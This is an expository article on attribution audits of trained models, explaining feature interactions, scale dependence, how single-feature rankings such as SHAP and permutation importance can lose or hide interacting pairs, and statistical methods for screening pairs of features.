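# Testing pairs of input features before ranking single features in audits of trained models

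## What an attribution audit asks, and what counts as an interaction

An attribution audit identifies which input features a trained model's outputs depend on, and how much. The features may be the fields of a loan application, the words of a medical note or the activity levels of genes. Most auditors produce a single-feature ranking, which lists the features in order of a score computed for each one separately. In pair screening, the auditor first searches over pairs of features, keeps those with high joint scores, and ranks single features afterwards, if at all. The two approaches can disagree because a model's response to one feature may depend on the value of another, which a list with one number per feature cannot record.

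For an auditor, a trained model is a function f, fitted to past examples, that takes p inputs, x₁ to xₚ, and returns a number such as a price or a probability of default. The function may contain hundreds of decision trees or millions of weights, so the auditor can't tell which inputs matter by reading it, but can change an input and observe the output. Permutation importance does this by shuffling one feature's values among the rows of a test set, which breaks that feature's link to the outcome, and measuring how much worse the predictions become. SHAP, another common method, divides each prediction among the features by averaging what each one contributes over all the orders in which the features could be added. The auditor can then rank features by the average size of their shares over many predictions.

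Recent audits of language models follow the same pattern. *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (2025) used SHAP to find which features drove the credit decisions of a language model and of a conventional tree-based model, then compared the language model's stated reasons with its SHAP results. *Interpretability-Guided Auditing for Clinical Language Models for Discharge Prediction* (2026) flagged single words that had high SHAP scores and also appeared on a list of discharge-related terms. In a note reading "Likely home tomorrow if pain controlled", the procedure masks "tomorrow" before retraining. Lenders have a legal reason to do such work, because United States law requires them to justify refusing credit (*SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management*, 2025).

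### Main effects and interactions

Two features interact when the effect of one depends on the value of the other. *Beyond Interaction Scores* (Gao and Sun, 2026) illustrates this with two small tables of predictions from a two-input model. In the first table, the features do not interact.

| | x₂ = 0 | x₂ = 1 | Effect of raising x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ = 1 | 100 | 120 | +20 |
| x₁ = 2 | 90 | 110 | +20 |
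| x₁ = 3 | 70 | 90 | +20 |

Each cell equals 100, plus 0, −10 or −30 depending on x₁, plus 0 or 20 depending on x₂. The parts that depend on x₁ alone and x₂ alone are called main effects. A function is additive if it can be written as f(x₁, x₂) = c + a(x₁) + b(x₂). The main effects don't have to be linear, and a(x₁) isn't linear here because it falls by 10 and then by 20.

The second table differs in one cell, at the bottom right.

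| | x₂ = 0 | x₂ = 1 | Effect of raising x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ = 1 | 100 | 120 | +20 |
| x₁ = 2 | 90 | 110 | +20 |
| x₁ = 3 | 70 | 130 | +60 |

Raising x₂ now adds 60 in the last row, and no choice of c, a and b reproduces the table. The effect of x₁ also depends on x₂. Moving x₁ from 2 to 3 lowers the prediction by 20 when x₂ is 0 and raises it by 20 when x₂ is 1. The average effect of x₂ is about 33 if the three rows count equally, but this doesn't match its effect in any row.

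Real models have more than two inputs, so an auditor needs a rule for handling the others. Gao and Sun set the two features to each combination of chosen values, keep the remaining features at their values in real rows of data, and average the predictions. The result, a partial-dependence surface, is a table like the two above, and the pair interacts if the table is not additive. *Error-controlled non-additive interaction discovery in machine learning models* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) uses a broader definition, under which a pair interacts unless the whole of f can be written as a sum of two functions, each of which leaves out one member of the pair. For example, if f is x₁x₂x₃, and x₃ averages zero and is independent of the rest, the surface for x₁ and x₂ is flat, but the two features still interact under the broader definition.

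Such interactions can be large. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (Oh, 2026) examines a random-forest model of medical charges. Smoking status alone moved the prediction up or down by an average of 7,776 dollars. The rest of the record raised the effect of smoking by an average of 7,198 dollars for smokers with a body-mass index of 30 or more, and reduced it by an average of 8,804 dollars for smokers below 30. These figures describe the model and are not estimates of smoking's causal effect. *Interpretation of interaction* (Berrington de González and Cox, 2007) also warns that a statistical interaction does not imply biological synergy or antagonism, only that the separate effects are not additive.

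### The output scale

Whether two features interact can depend on the scale used for the outcome. The product x₁x₂ is an interaction, but for positive inputs its logarithm is log x₁ + log x₂, which is additive. *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024), a statistics textbook, gives an example with 1,000 simulated data points in which the outcome is the exponential of x₁ + x₂ plus noise. The interaction is statistically significant in a regression on the raw outcome but not in one on its logarithm.

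This problem arises in credit models because they have two natural output scales. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2026) describes a conventional scorecard, in which each characteristic of the applicant earns points and the points add up to a score. The score is measured in log odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probability of default to the probability of no default. Suppose that the log odds start at −4 and that a missed payment and heavy card use each add 2.

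| Applicant's record | Log odds of default | Probability of default |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | −4 | 1.8% |
| Missed payment only | −2 | 11.9% |
| Heavy card use only | −2 | 11.9% |
| Both | 0 | 50.0% |

The model is exactly additive in log odds, but in probability a missed payment adds about 10 percentage points for a light card user and 38 for a heavy one. A logistic model can therefore show an interaction in its probabilities when its builder specified none, which *Non-significant p-values?* attributes to the conversion between the scales. *Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials* gives three standard formulas for the interaction among four such risks, and they produce different results for the invented applicants. The interaction is positive on the difference scale (0.28, where 0 means none), negative on the risk-ratio scale (0.63, where 1 means none) and absent on the odds-ratio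 scale (exactly 1).

The probability scale also compresses effects near 0 and 1. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) gives the example of a hospital triage note with two redundant warning flags. Removing one flag lowers the log odds from 4.5 to 2.8, a substantial loss of evidence, but lowers the probability only from 0.989 to 0.943.

The data alone cannot determine which scale is right. Berrington de González and Cox discuss a study of lung cancer in which smoking multiplied the risk by 21.7, asbestos exposure by 10.2 and the two together by 43.1. Adding the two excess risks predicts a combined factor of 30.9, while multiplying the two factors predicts 221.3. The observed figure was significantly below the multiplicative prediction but not significantly above the additive one. The exposures therefore showed a negative interaction on the multiplicative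 scale and no significant interaction on the additive scale. The investigators wanted to know whether asbestos workers needed a special campaign against smoking. That depends on the number of extra cases per person, which the additive scale measures, and on that scale the answer was no.

Berrington de González and Cox call an interaction removable if some transformation of the outcome makes the effects additive. An interaction that reverses the direction of an effect is not removable, because rescaling the outcome cannot turn a rise into a fall. In one cohort, a type of hormone therapy was associated with a 54% higher risk of endometrial cancer among women with a body-mass index under 25 and a 33% lower risk among those at 30 or above. The changed cell in the second table above has the same property. Removable interactions are common, however. *Choice of phenotype scale is critical in biobank-based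 G×E tests* (Costantino, Fonseca and colleagues, 2026) reports 188 significant interactions between sex and polygenic scores (sums of many small genetic effects) across 32 traits in the UK Biobank. Log-transforming the trait removed 23.4% of them, and some power transformation removed 46.3%.

Asking whether two features interact means little unless the scale is specified. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* points out that if two factors both cause an outcome, the effect of one must vary with the other on the additive scale, the multiplicative scale or both. Auditing tools have a scale built in. For a classifier, Gao and Sun use log odds and Oh uses predicted probability, so for the four applicants above, the first method would find no interaction and the second would find one. The scale also affects averaging. In an example from Sudjianto and Burakov, log odds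 of 0 and 4 average to 2, but averaging the corresponding probabilities and converting back gives 1.05. For tests of whether drugs reinforce each other, *A shape-constrained regression and wild bootstrap framework for reproducible drug synergy testing* recommends reporting results on two or more scales when the right one is uncertain, which seems sensible for model audits too.

Interaction also differs from joint effect. The joint effect of two features is how well they predict or separate the outcome together, whether or not they interact. Qiao, Liu and Marron (2014) select pairs by joint effect in *Significance Analysis for Pairwise Variable Selection in Classification*. Interaction is only the departure from additivity. In the first table of predictions above, x₁ and x₂ together determine every cell, so their joint effect is as strong as possible, but their interaction is zero. The distinction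 matters when reading pair scores because Chen, Jiang and colleagues argue that many existing scores pick out pairs of features that are both important but have no synergy.

### Three targets

A report that "income and age interact" can be about the data-generating process, the fitted model or the learner, a distinction Burk, Ewald and colleagues (2026) make in *xplainfi*, a software package for measuring feature importance. If it is about the data-generating process, it means that default depends on income differently at different ages in the world that produced the data. If it is about the fitted model, it describes one function f, whether or not the interaction exists in the world. If it is about the learner, it means that the learning algorithm would produce the same pattern again if someone trained it on fresh data from the same source.

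The first two questions can have different answers even for simple models. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, leaving out body-mass index. Two versions of the Shapley calculation gave body-mass index different amounts of credit, and neither was wrong. The version that breaks the correlations among features gave it none, since the model never used it. The version that keeps the correlations gave it some, since it carries information about the features that the model did use.

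They then matched each version to a purpose. To test which would better help loan applicants lower their predicted risk, they changed features in ranked order and measured the predicted log odds of default. The ranking that ignored correlations lowered the odds much faster because it identified inputs the model used. To test which was better for biological discovery, they simulated a drug response from 40 of 1,000 genes, fitted a model, and ranked the genes. The ranking that accounted for correlations recovered more of the true 40, because a sparse model tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop others that matter just as much.

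The learner is a separate target from the fitted model because fitted models absorb noise. Gao and Sun point out that almost any pair of features will show a slight interaction in a fitted model, even when the data contain none. They count an interaction as real when the same algorithm, trained on separate rows, learns it again at a meaningful strength. Single-feature rankings have the same weakness. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a result about collinear features, which carry nearly the same information. Two auditors who train the same model with different random seeds may disagree about whether it depends on a protected attribute, such as race. Retraining with new seeds, as *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* did 100 times, exposes the instability caused by the seed. Only new data can show the instability caused by which customers were sampled.

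An algorithm may learn the same wrong pair every time, so repetition does not establish a fact about the world. For instance, it may learn a proxy pair, whose members are merely correlated with those of the true pair. Gao and Sun accept this and count such a pair as real for the model.

The right target depends on who is asking. An auditor examining a refused loan asks about the fitted model, since that model made the decision. Sudjianto and Burakov note that under United States rules the stated reasons must relate to factors the lender actually considered or scored. Whether a retrained model would behave differently is irrelevant to that applicant. A scientist looking for genes that affect a disease asks about the data-generating process and has little interest in any one model. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (2024) treats learning about that process as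 the goal in many analyses. A developer asks about the learner. For example, an insurer's pricing team deciding whether to write a vehicle-age-by-brand term into its tariff needs to know that the pattern will persist after the next training run. But a developer hunting a bug in one deployed model has the auditor's question, and *Marginal Contribution Feature Importance* (2020) contrasts an engineer in that position, who asks about the model, with a scientist studying nature. Scores that suit one of these questions may not suit another, and the mismatch between question, data and algorithm is the central theme of *Null importance* (2026).

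### Chance, and the number of pairs

A pair of features can get a high score by chance. Statisticians check for this by comparing the score with those expected under a null hypothesis, a precise statement that there is nothing to find, such as "these two features have no relation to default". A permutation test estimates those expected scores from the data. The analyst scores the pair, shuffles the default labels among the applicants to break any link to the features, and scores the pair again. Repeating the shuffling and scoring many times shows how large the score gets by chance alone.

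The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis were true, of a score at least as high as the observed one. If 3 of 99 shuffled scores match or exceed the real score, counting the real score among them gives a p-value of (3 + 1)/(99 + 1), or 0.04. With B shuffles, the p-value cannot fall below 1/(B + 1), which is 0.01 for 99 shuffles. A p-value of 0.04 does not mean a 4% chance that the null hypothesis is true, and a tiny one does not mean a large effect or a well-chosen scale. In the study by Costantino and colleagues, the interaction between sex and the genetic score for height had a p-value of 2 × 10⁻²⁹ with height in centimetres and 0.09 after taking logarithms. Shuffling the labels removes main effects as well as interactions, so a low p-value from that test shows that the pair is related to the outcome, but not necessarily that its members interact.

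An audit that tests every pair of p features runs p(p − 1)/2 tests. That is 45 tests for 10 features, 1,225 for 50, and 499,500 for a study of 1,000 genes. If none of the 1,225 pairs interact and the analyst keeps every pair with a p-value below 0.05, about 61 will pass by chance.

One remedy is to make even a single false finding unlikely. The simplest way is to divide 0.05 by the number of pairs, which for 1,225 pairs requires p-values no higher than about 0.00004 and at least 24,499 shuffles. Burk and colleagues recommend this strictness for confirming a claim. For exploration, they consider it often sufficient to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of false findings among those reported. Procedures such as Benjamini–Hochberg do this by setting the cut-off from the whole sorted list of p-values. The more conservative Benjamini–Yekutieli version remains valid however the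 tests depend on one another, which is useful here because pairs that share a feature are seldom independent. The false discovery rate is an average over repeated studies, so the actual share of false findings in a single study, the false discovery proportion, can be higher. For example, a method that holds the rate to 5% may still return 20 pairs of which three are false, a proportion of 15%.

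## How single-feature rankings lose or hide a pair

Testing all 1,225 pairs of 50 features takes far more work than ranking the 50 features one by one. The reason to do it anyway is that a ranking can go wrong in two ways when features interact. It can lose a feature by scoring it no higher than one the model doesn't use, or it can hide a pair by ranking both features near the top as if they were separate influences. Which of these happens depends on the ranking method, and a very small model is enough to show the difference.

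Let the model be f = x₁x₂, where each input is +1 or −1 with equal probability, independently of the other. The output is +1 when the inputs match and −1 when they differ. Flipping either input always reverses the output, so both matter. But knowing only one input doesn't help predict the output, which is still +1 half the time. Suppose also that the outcome equals f exactly and that the data contain a third input, x₃, which the model ignores.

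### Methods that lose both features

The simplest rankings compare each feature with the outcome on its own. Li, Chen and Tong (2021), in *A flexible model-free prediction-based framework for feature ranking*, list the usual scores as Pearson correlation, the t test and the Wilcoxon rank-sum test. The correlation between x₁ and f depends on the average of x₁ × f, which equals the average of x₁²x₂. Since x₁² is always 1, this is the average of x₂, which is zero. The same holds for x₂, so both features tie with x₃. A different one-feature score would not help, because x₁ and the output are statistically independent. Li and colleagues propose ranking features by the lowest classification error that each can achieve alone, and here that error is 50% for all three.

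Partial dependence uses the model as well as the data. For a single feature, it gives a curve of average predictions instead of a surface. Greenwell, Boehmke and McCarthy (2018), in *A Simple and Effective Model-Based Variable Importance Measure*, rank features by how far each one's curve departs from flat. They measure this with the curve's standard deviation or, for a categorical feature, its range divided by four.

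The predictions from f equal x₂ when x₁ is set to +1 and −x₂ when x₁ is set to −1. Both average zero, so the curve is flat and the score is 0. Greenwell and colleagues warn that these curves can mislead when interactions are strong, and mention an alternative that draws one curve per row instead of averaging. For f, half of those curves would rise and half would fall.

Something close to this occurs in real data. In *Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition*, Hiabu, Meyer and Wright (2022) examined a model of bicycle rentals and found that whether a day was a working day had no main effect but interacted strongly with the hour. On working days the model predicted more rentals in the morning and fewer at night and around noon, and these differences cancelled in the average.

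### Methods that keep the features but hide the pair

Permutation importance keeps both features. The error here is the average squared difference between prediction and outcome. When the auditor shuffles x₁, half of the rows keep the same value, and their error stays at 0. In the other half, x₁ changes sign, so the prediction is wrong by 2 and the squared error is 4. The average rises from 0 to 2. This agrees with a general result in *MDA for random forests* (Bénard, Da Veiga and Scornet, 2021) that, for independent inputs, the score is twice the explained variance lost without the feature. Without x₁, the best prediction is always 0, which explains none of the output's variance of 1, so the score is 2.

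The score for x₂ is also 2, and the score for x₃ is 0. The ranking is correct, but the additive model x₁ + x₂ produces exactly the same scores. (When inputs are correlated, shuffling also creates unrealistic rows, which is a separate problem.)

Shapley values, the shares that SHAP reports, also keep both features. To add a feature, the calculation fixes it at its actual value while the features not yet added still vary as they do in the data. The feature's contribution is the resulting change in the average prediction. Sarpong and Commey (2026) note in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that versions of the calculation that break correlations between features agree with versions that keep them only when the features are independent, as they are here.

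For f, only two orders matter. If x₁ comes first, fixing it leaves the average at 0, because x₂ still varies. If x₁ comes second, x₂ is already fixed, and the average moves from 0 to x₁x₂. The Shapley value of x₁ is the mean of these two contributions, x₁x₂/2, and x₂ has the same value. Hiabu and colleagues give the general rule for the version that ignores correlations. A feature's Shapley value is its main effect, plus half of every two-way interaction it takes part in, a third of every three-way interaction, and so on. Since f has no main effects, each feature's value is half of the interaction.

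| Score | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ (ignored by the model) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the output | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Spread of the partial-dependence curve | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Permutation importance | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Average size of the Shapley value | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

Importance scores built into tree models can also fail by keeping one member of the pair and losing the other. *Explaining the data or explaining a model?* (2020) tests the exclusive-or function, which is 1 when two binary inputs differ and 0 when they match. This is f with different labels. The built-in score of XGBoost, a popular library for tree models, gave all the weight to one input and none to the other. A tree has to split on one input first, which improves nothing, so the input used in the second split gets credit for the whole improvement.

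### The same reasons from different models

At the input (1, 1), f and the additive model g = (x₁ + x₂)/2 both output 1. Both models' outputs average 0, so the features share a difference of 1, and each gets 0.5 under either model. The two models' outputs at the other inputs are quite different.

| x₁ | x₂ | f = x₁x₂ | g = (x₁ + x₂)/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| −1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
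| −1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |

Suppose a lender refuses anyone whose score is 0 or higher, and x₁ and x₂ are two entries on the applicant's record. An applicant at (1, 1) receives a letter that lists the two entries as equal reasons for the refusal. If the lender uses g, the applicant must change both entries, since changing one only lowers the score to 0. If the lender uses f, changing either entry alone is enough, but an applicant who sensibly changes both will be refused again. The letter is the same in both cases, even though it correctly lists the factors that the model used.

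This matters if the reasons are meant to show people what would have changed the decision. In a 2025 ruling on automated decisions, the Court of Justice of the European Union suggested telling people to what extent a change in their data would have led to a different result. An auditor can find this out by running the model again on an altered record, but not from the two scores of 0.5.

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a much more general version of this problem. The theorem covers methods whose attributions add up to the difference between the prediction and a baseline average, and which treat the parts of an additive model separately. SHAP meets both conditions. For continuous inputs and models as flexible as ordinary neural networks, many pairs of models share the same attributions but respond in completely different ways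 when one feature changes. Someone who uses only the attributions to decide whether to raise or lower a feature is therefore not guaranteed to do better than guessing at random. This is a worst-case result and doesn't apply to linear models, but the methods also performed poorly in the paper's experiments on eight standard datasets. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend repeatedly querying the model with the feature changed.

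A feature's effect can even be positive in some of the orders that a Shapley value averages and negative in others. In *Do Not Trust Additive Explanations* (2019), Gosiewska and Biecek explain a random forest's prediction that a two-year-old boy in second class on the Titanic had a 96% chance of survival. If they add ticket class before age, second class lowers the chance by 6.6 percentage points. If they add age first, second class raises it by 48 points. SHAP gave a single figure of +24 points. They also searched for interactions in models trained on 28 public datasets, and found at least one in about half of the random-forest explanations. Some of these were probably false alarms, since the search also flagged about 15% of the explanations of models that were additive by construction.

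### Averaging over many predictions

To rank features for a whole model, the auditor must combine each feature's Shapley values from many predictions into one number. A plain average fails because positive and negative values cancel. Under f, the value for x₁ is +0.5 in half of the rows and −0.5 in the other half, so it averages zero. It also averages zero under g, where it equals x₁/2. When features are independent, this average is zero for every feature of every model, because Shapley values measure departures from the average prediction.

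Auditors therefore usually average the absolute values. This gives each feature a score of 0.5 under f, so both move up from the bottom of the list. But each feature also scores 0.5 under g, so the two models have identical rankings and scores. Taking absolute values removes the signs, which contained the evidence of the pairing. When x₁ is +1, its Shapley value under f is +0.5 or −0.5 depending on x₂, while under g it is always +0.5. A scatter plot of the Shapley values against x₁ would preserve this difference, but it would not show which feature x₁ interacts with.

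Hiabu and colleagues show the same loss in a model of x₁ + x₃ + x₂x₃ − 2x₂x₃x₄. Ranked by average absolute SHAP value, x₁ and x₃ were equally important, and x₂ and x₄ were less important. These rankings do not show that x₁ acts entirely alone, that x₂ and x₄ act only through interactions, or that x₃ acts both alone and through interactions.

Single-feature scores in real models hide similar differences. Oh compared pairs of SHAP values that were within 10% of each other, leaving out features with no clear role in the prediction. In 45% to 57% of these pairs, depending on the dataset, the two features acted in different ways. For example, one acted alone and the other only in combination with the rest of the record. In a model that rates wine quality, alcohol had SHAP values of 0.170 for one wine and 0.175 for another, but its interaction with the wine's other properties contributed 0.008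 for the first and 0.078 for the second. *Beyond feature attribution* (2026) warns that readers of such scores may conclude that the model evaluates each feature independently. Shapley interaction scores avoid this by giving pairs their own share of the prediction.

### Adding a weak main effect

The product example is extreme because its main effects are exactly zero. Suppose instead that the model is x₁x₂ + 0.2x₁ + 0.3x₃, so x₁ has a weak main effect and x₃ a slightly stronger one.

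| Score | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the output | 0.19 | 0 | 0.28 |
| Spread of the partial-dependence curve | 0.2 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Permutation importance | 2.08 | 2 | 0.18 |
| Average size of the Shapley value | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

Correlation and partial dependence now detect x₁, but they rank it below x₃ and still miss x₂. An auditor who kept the top two features would discard x₂, even though flipping it changes the output by 2 and flipping x₃ changes it by only 0.6. Even x₁'s correlation of 0.19 may not stand out in a sample of 100 rows, where chance alone typically produces correlations of about 0.1 in either direction.

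Adding the main effect leaves the average size of the Shapley value for x₁ at 0.5, because the size rises to 0.7 when x₂ is +1 and falls to 0.3 when x₂ is −1. Hiabu and colleagues suggest averaging the size of each part separately and then adding the averages, which would give 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7.

If the main effect were 0.5 instead of 0.2, the two parts would cancel completely at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1. The Shapley value for x₁ would then be zero, although flipping x₁ would still change the output by 1. Zero attribution therefore doesn't show that a feature has no effect. Bilodeau and colleagues point to a study of clinical trials that inferred from near-zero Shapley values that some eligibility rules had no effect on patients' survival.

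Main effects can also come from the mix of cases in the data. In the earlier example, f = x₁x₂, if x₂ is +1 in 60% of rows, its average is 0.2. The partial-dependence curve for x₁ then runs from −0.2 to +0.2, so x₁ is no longer lost. Real data are seldom balanced enough for main effects to cancel exactly. Greenwell and colleagues trained a neural network on simulated data with ten inputs between 0 and 1. Five of the inputs affected the outcome, two of them only through the term 10 sin(πx₁x₂). Over that range the term has main effects as well as an interaction, and the partial-dependence score ranked all five relevant inputs above the five irrelevant ones. The ranking therefore lost neither member of the pair, though it hid the interaction between them.

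### The case for ranking single features

Ranking features one at a time takes little compute. Li and colleagues defend one-at-a-time comparisons partly because a joint model may be impractical in studies with huge numbers of candidate features, such as genome-wide searches. Scoring every pair is slow, taking 41 seconds per explained prediction in Oh's tests with 50 features. Interactions also make some guarantees much harder to compute. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) studies explanations that provably contain just enough features to fix a prediction. These are easier to compute for additive neural networks than for general ones, but allowing even low-order interactions makes the worst-case computation exponential.

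Scores for single features are also based on more data. If an auditor divides each feature into ten equal bands, 1,000 records leave about 100 in each band, but only about 10 in each combination of bands for two independent features. Oh scored pairs repeatedly on one fixed model, using fresh background samples each time, and compared the resulting rankings with a measure that equals 1 when two rankings are identical. Two sampling-based methods scored 0.86 and 0.77, while an exact method for tree models gave the same ranking every time. But single-feature rankings are not very stable either. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

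The strongest argument for single-feature rankings is probably that people can read them. A list of 50 scores fits on a page, and a scientist can check any entry with a boxplot or a histogram. Gosiewska and Biecek argue for including interactions but concede that this may make explanations harder to understand. When a model's main effects dominate, interactions may add very little to the explanation. Greenwell and colleagues found the same three leading features in a house-price model whether they used partial dependence or the model's built-in importance scores.

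Auditors can also choose a single-feature score that is sensitive to interactions. For example, Oh first ranked features by how much each one's effect changed with the rest of the record, then scored pairs among only the top 12. In simulations with up to 200 features, those 12 always included all ten features that truly interacted. With 50 features, this method reduced the time for each prediction from 41 seconds to 4 and recovered as many true pairs as the full search.

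## Searching for pairs before ranking single features

Oh's shortcut of scoring pairs among just 12 of 50 features works only if the initial ranking keeps the features that interact. Statisticians face the same problem when they shorten the list of candidates in data with thousands of features, a step they call screening. They can screen in either of two orders. In the marginal-first order, the analyst scores features one at a time, keeps those with strong main effects, and tests pairs only among them. In the interaction-first order, the analyst searches for interactions before discarding any feature for lack of a main effect.

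Most of these methods are meant to detect interactions in the data-generating process, but an auditor can apply the same scores to a trained model by replacing the measured outcome with the model's predictions.

### Keeping the strongest features first

Geneticists have a strong reason to test single features before pairs, because a genome-wide study may record 500,000 SNPs (positions where people's DNA commonly differs by one letter), which form over 100 billion pairs. In 2008, Kooperberg and LeBlanc suggested testing for interactions only between SNPs with significant main effects. Manning, Ngwa and colleagues (2009), in *Incorporating biological knowledge in the search for gene × gene interaction*, applied this to rheumatoid arthritis, using data on 495,766 SNPs from 2,055 people. They found 178 SNPs whose main effects had p-values below 0.0001. They ran 15,383 tests on pairs of these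 SNPs, so the p-value cut-off for each test was 0.05/15,383, or about 0.000003. Testing every pair in the genome would have required a cut-off of about 4 × 10⁻¹³.

Two pairs passed. Manning and colleagues then shuffled the disease labels 1,000 times, repeating the procedure each time, and rarely found as many significant pairs (p = 0.003). However, those tests did not adjust for HLA-DRB1, the strongest known genetic risk for the disease. With that adjustment, the smallest p-value was 0.000057, which missed the cut-off. Manning and colleagues acknowledge that the method cannot find interactions between SNPs without main effects, but add that a search of the whole genome also has very little power to find them.

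*Two-stage strategies to detect gene × gene interactions in case-control data* (Barhdadi and Dubé, 2007) compared two versions of the idea. In the "simultaneous" version, both SNPs must pass a lenient test of their main effects. In the "conditional" version, one SNP must pass a strict test, and the analyst then pairs it with every other SNP in the data.

### Heredity

The marginal-first order assumes heredity. The simultaneous version relies on strong heredity, under which two features interact only if both have main effects. Weak heredity, which the conditional version relies on, requires a main effect from at least one of them.

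The assumption is common in industrial experiments, where engineers set each of many factors to a high or low level and look for the few that matter. *Design of Experiments for Screening* (2015) notes that looking only at main effects requires a "firm belief" in strong heredity. *Deep Adaptive Bayesian Screening* (2026) still imposes strong heredity, and calls it a modelling assumption. Strong heredity makes the computation manageable because the procedure first draws a set of active factors and then considers only the interactions among them. If three of ten factors are active, it considers three possible pairs instead of 45.

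The earlier example f = x₁x₂, with inputs of +1 or −1, violates both forms of heredity. *Interaction Pursuit with Feature Screening and Selection* (Fan, Kong and colleagues, 2016) cites a breast-cancer study that reported a real interaction without main effects. Whether heredity holds inside a trained model, such as a language model, is a separate empirical question.

A marginal ranking can miss the pair even when heredity holds. If u and v are the same two inputs recoded as 0 or 1, then f becomes 4uv − 2u − 2v + 1. This formula has a term for each feature, so it satisfies strong heredity, yet neither feature is correlated with the output. Marginal screening works only if each feature is associated with the outcome on its own, and having a term in the formula doesn't guarantee that.

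### Preferring main effects without requiring them

A looser rule is to prefer a main effect to an interaction when both explain the data equally well. *Reluctant Interaction Modeling* (2019) calls this the reluctance principle. Unlike heredity, it allows an interaction between two features even when neither has a main effect.

*Univariate-Guided Interaction Modeling* (2025) describes the accompanying algorithm, sprinter, in three steps. The analyst first fits the outcome using main effects alone, with the lasso, a form of regression that sets weak coefficients to zero. The analyst then correlates what this fit leaves unexplained with the product of every pair of features and keeps the highest-scoring pairs. Finally, the analyst runs another lasso to select among those pairs. *Reluctant generalized additive modeling* (2019) explains that interactions enter the model only to capture signal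 that main effects could not.

For f = x₁x₂, the main effects explain nothing, so all of f remains and the product x₁x₂ matches it exactly. Sprinter would therefore find this pair. It makes only one pass over the pairs, so it uses less time and memory than methods that repeatedly refit all the interactions. Because sprinter favors main effects, when an interaction closely resembles a main effect, it will report the main effect even if the interaction is the true cause.

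### Interaction pursuit: scoring features by their squares

Fan and colleagues' interaction pursuit still scores features one at a time, but it can keep a feature that has no main effect. It standardizes each feature to mean 0 and variance 1, then correlates the feature's square with the square of the outcome.

Suppose the outcome is y = x₁x₂ plus noise, where the features are independent and standard normal. As in the earlier product example, x₁ and y are uncorrelated. But when x₁ is far from zero, y tends to be far from zero too, in either direction. The covariance with y² is 2 for both x₁² and x₂², and 0 for the square of every other feature.

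Fan and colleagues prove a more general formula for independent normal features. If the outcome is a sum of main effects βⱼxⱼ and products γⱼₖxⱼxₖ, plus noise, then

cov(xⱼ², y²) = 2(βⱼ² + the sum of γⱼₖ² over all partners k).

A feature therefore scores highly if it has a strong main effect, strong interactions or both. The analyst keeps the top features, forms every pair among them, and uses a regression method like the lasso to choose the final terms. With p features, this takes p scores instead of p(p − 1)/2. *Univariate-Guided Interaction Modeling* describes interaction pursuit as selecting strong main effects first, but the purpose of the squared score is to avoid requiring a strong main effect.

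Interaction pursuit cannot find the pair in f = x₁x₂ when both features take only the values +1 and −1, because their squares are always 1 and cannot correlate with anything. This limitation matters for audits, since the method would have the same trouble with any yes-or-no field that splits the data evenly.

### Scoring every pair

Other interaction-first methods give each pair its own score. Reese, Dai and Fu (2018), in *Strong Sure Screening of Ultra-high Dimensional Categorical Data*, extend correlation from two variables to three with joint cumulant interaction screening (JCIS). JCIS centers the outcome and both features at their means, multiplies the three together, and averages over the rows. The score is the absolute value of this average divided by the product of the three standard deviations. For f = x₁x₂ with inputs of +1 or −1, the true pair scores 1 and any pair that includes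 x₃ scores 0. If the outcome is a sum of main effects and the features are independent, every pair scores 0.

The Kendall interaction filter is for outcomes that fall into classes, such as default and repayment. Anzarmou, Mkhadri and Oualkacha (2020), in *The Kendall Interaction Filter for Variable Interaction Screening*, look for pairs of features whose relationship differs between classes. They measure the relationship with Kendall's tau, which compares rows two at a time. It is the share of comparisons in which both features rise together, minus the share in which one rises and the other falls. The score is

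w = the sum over classes k of πₖ|τₖ − τ|,

where πₖ is the share of rows in class k, τₖ is Kendall's tau within that class, and τ is its value over all rows. If two features always rise together among defaulters and always move in opposite directions among an equal number of repayers, τ is 0 and the score is 1, the maximum.

A high score doesn't always mean an interaction in log odds. Suppose two independent features are spread evenly between −1 and 1, and applicants default whenever their sum is above zero. Tau is 0 overall but −1/3 within each class, because a defaulter with a low value on one feature must have a high value on the other. The pair scores 1/3. Yet a logistic model of x₁ + x₂, which is additive in log odds, can match this rule as closely as needed if it is steep enough.

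*BOLT-SSI* (Zhou, Dai and colleagues, 2019) removes main effects explicitly. Its basic method, SSI, fits two regressions for every pair, one with both main effects and another that adds the product of the two features. The pair's score is the improvement in log-likelihood, a measure of how well a model fits the data. This separates interaction from joint effect, at least for these two features.

BOLT-SSI is a faster approximation. It sorts each feature's values into two or three levels and splits a continuous outcome at its median. Comparing the two regressions then requires only the number of rows in each combination of levels. BOLT-SSI stores each level as a string of bits, with one bit per row, so a single AND operation on two strings marks the rows that belong to both levels. Zhou and colleagues used BOLT-SSI to screen about 50 billion pairs of SNPs in data on 5,123 people.

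| Method | What it scores | Statistic |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal screening | Each feature | Correlation of the feature with the outcome |
| Interaction pursuit | Each feature, then forms pairs among those kept | Correlation of the squared feature with the squared outcome |
| JCIS | Every pair | Scaled average of the product of the outcome and both features, after centring |
| Kendall interaction filter | Every pair | Difference between the features' association within classes and overall |
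| SSI and BOLT-SSI | Every pair | Improvement in fit from adding an interaction to both main effects |

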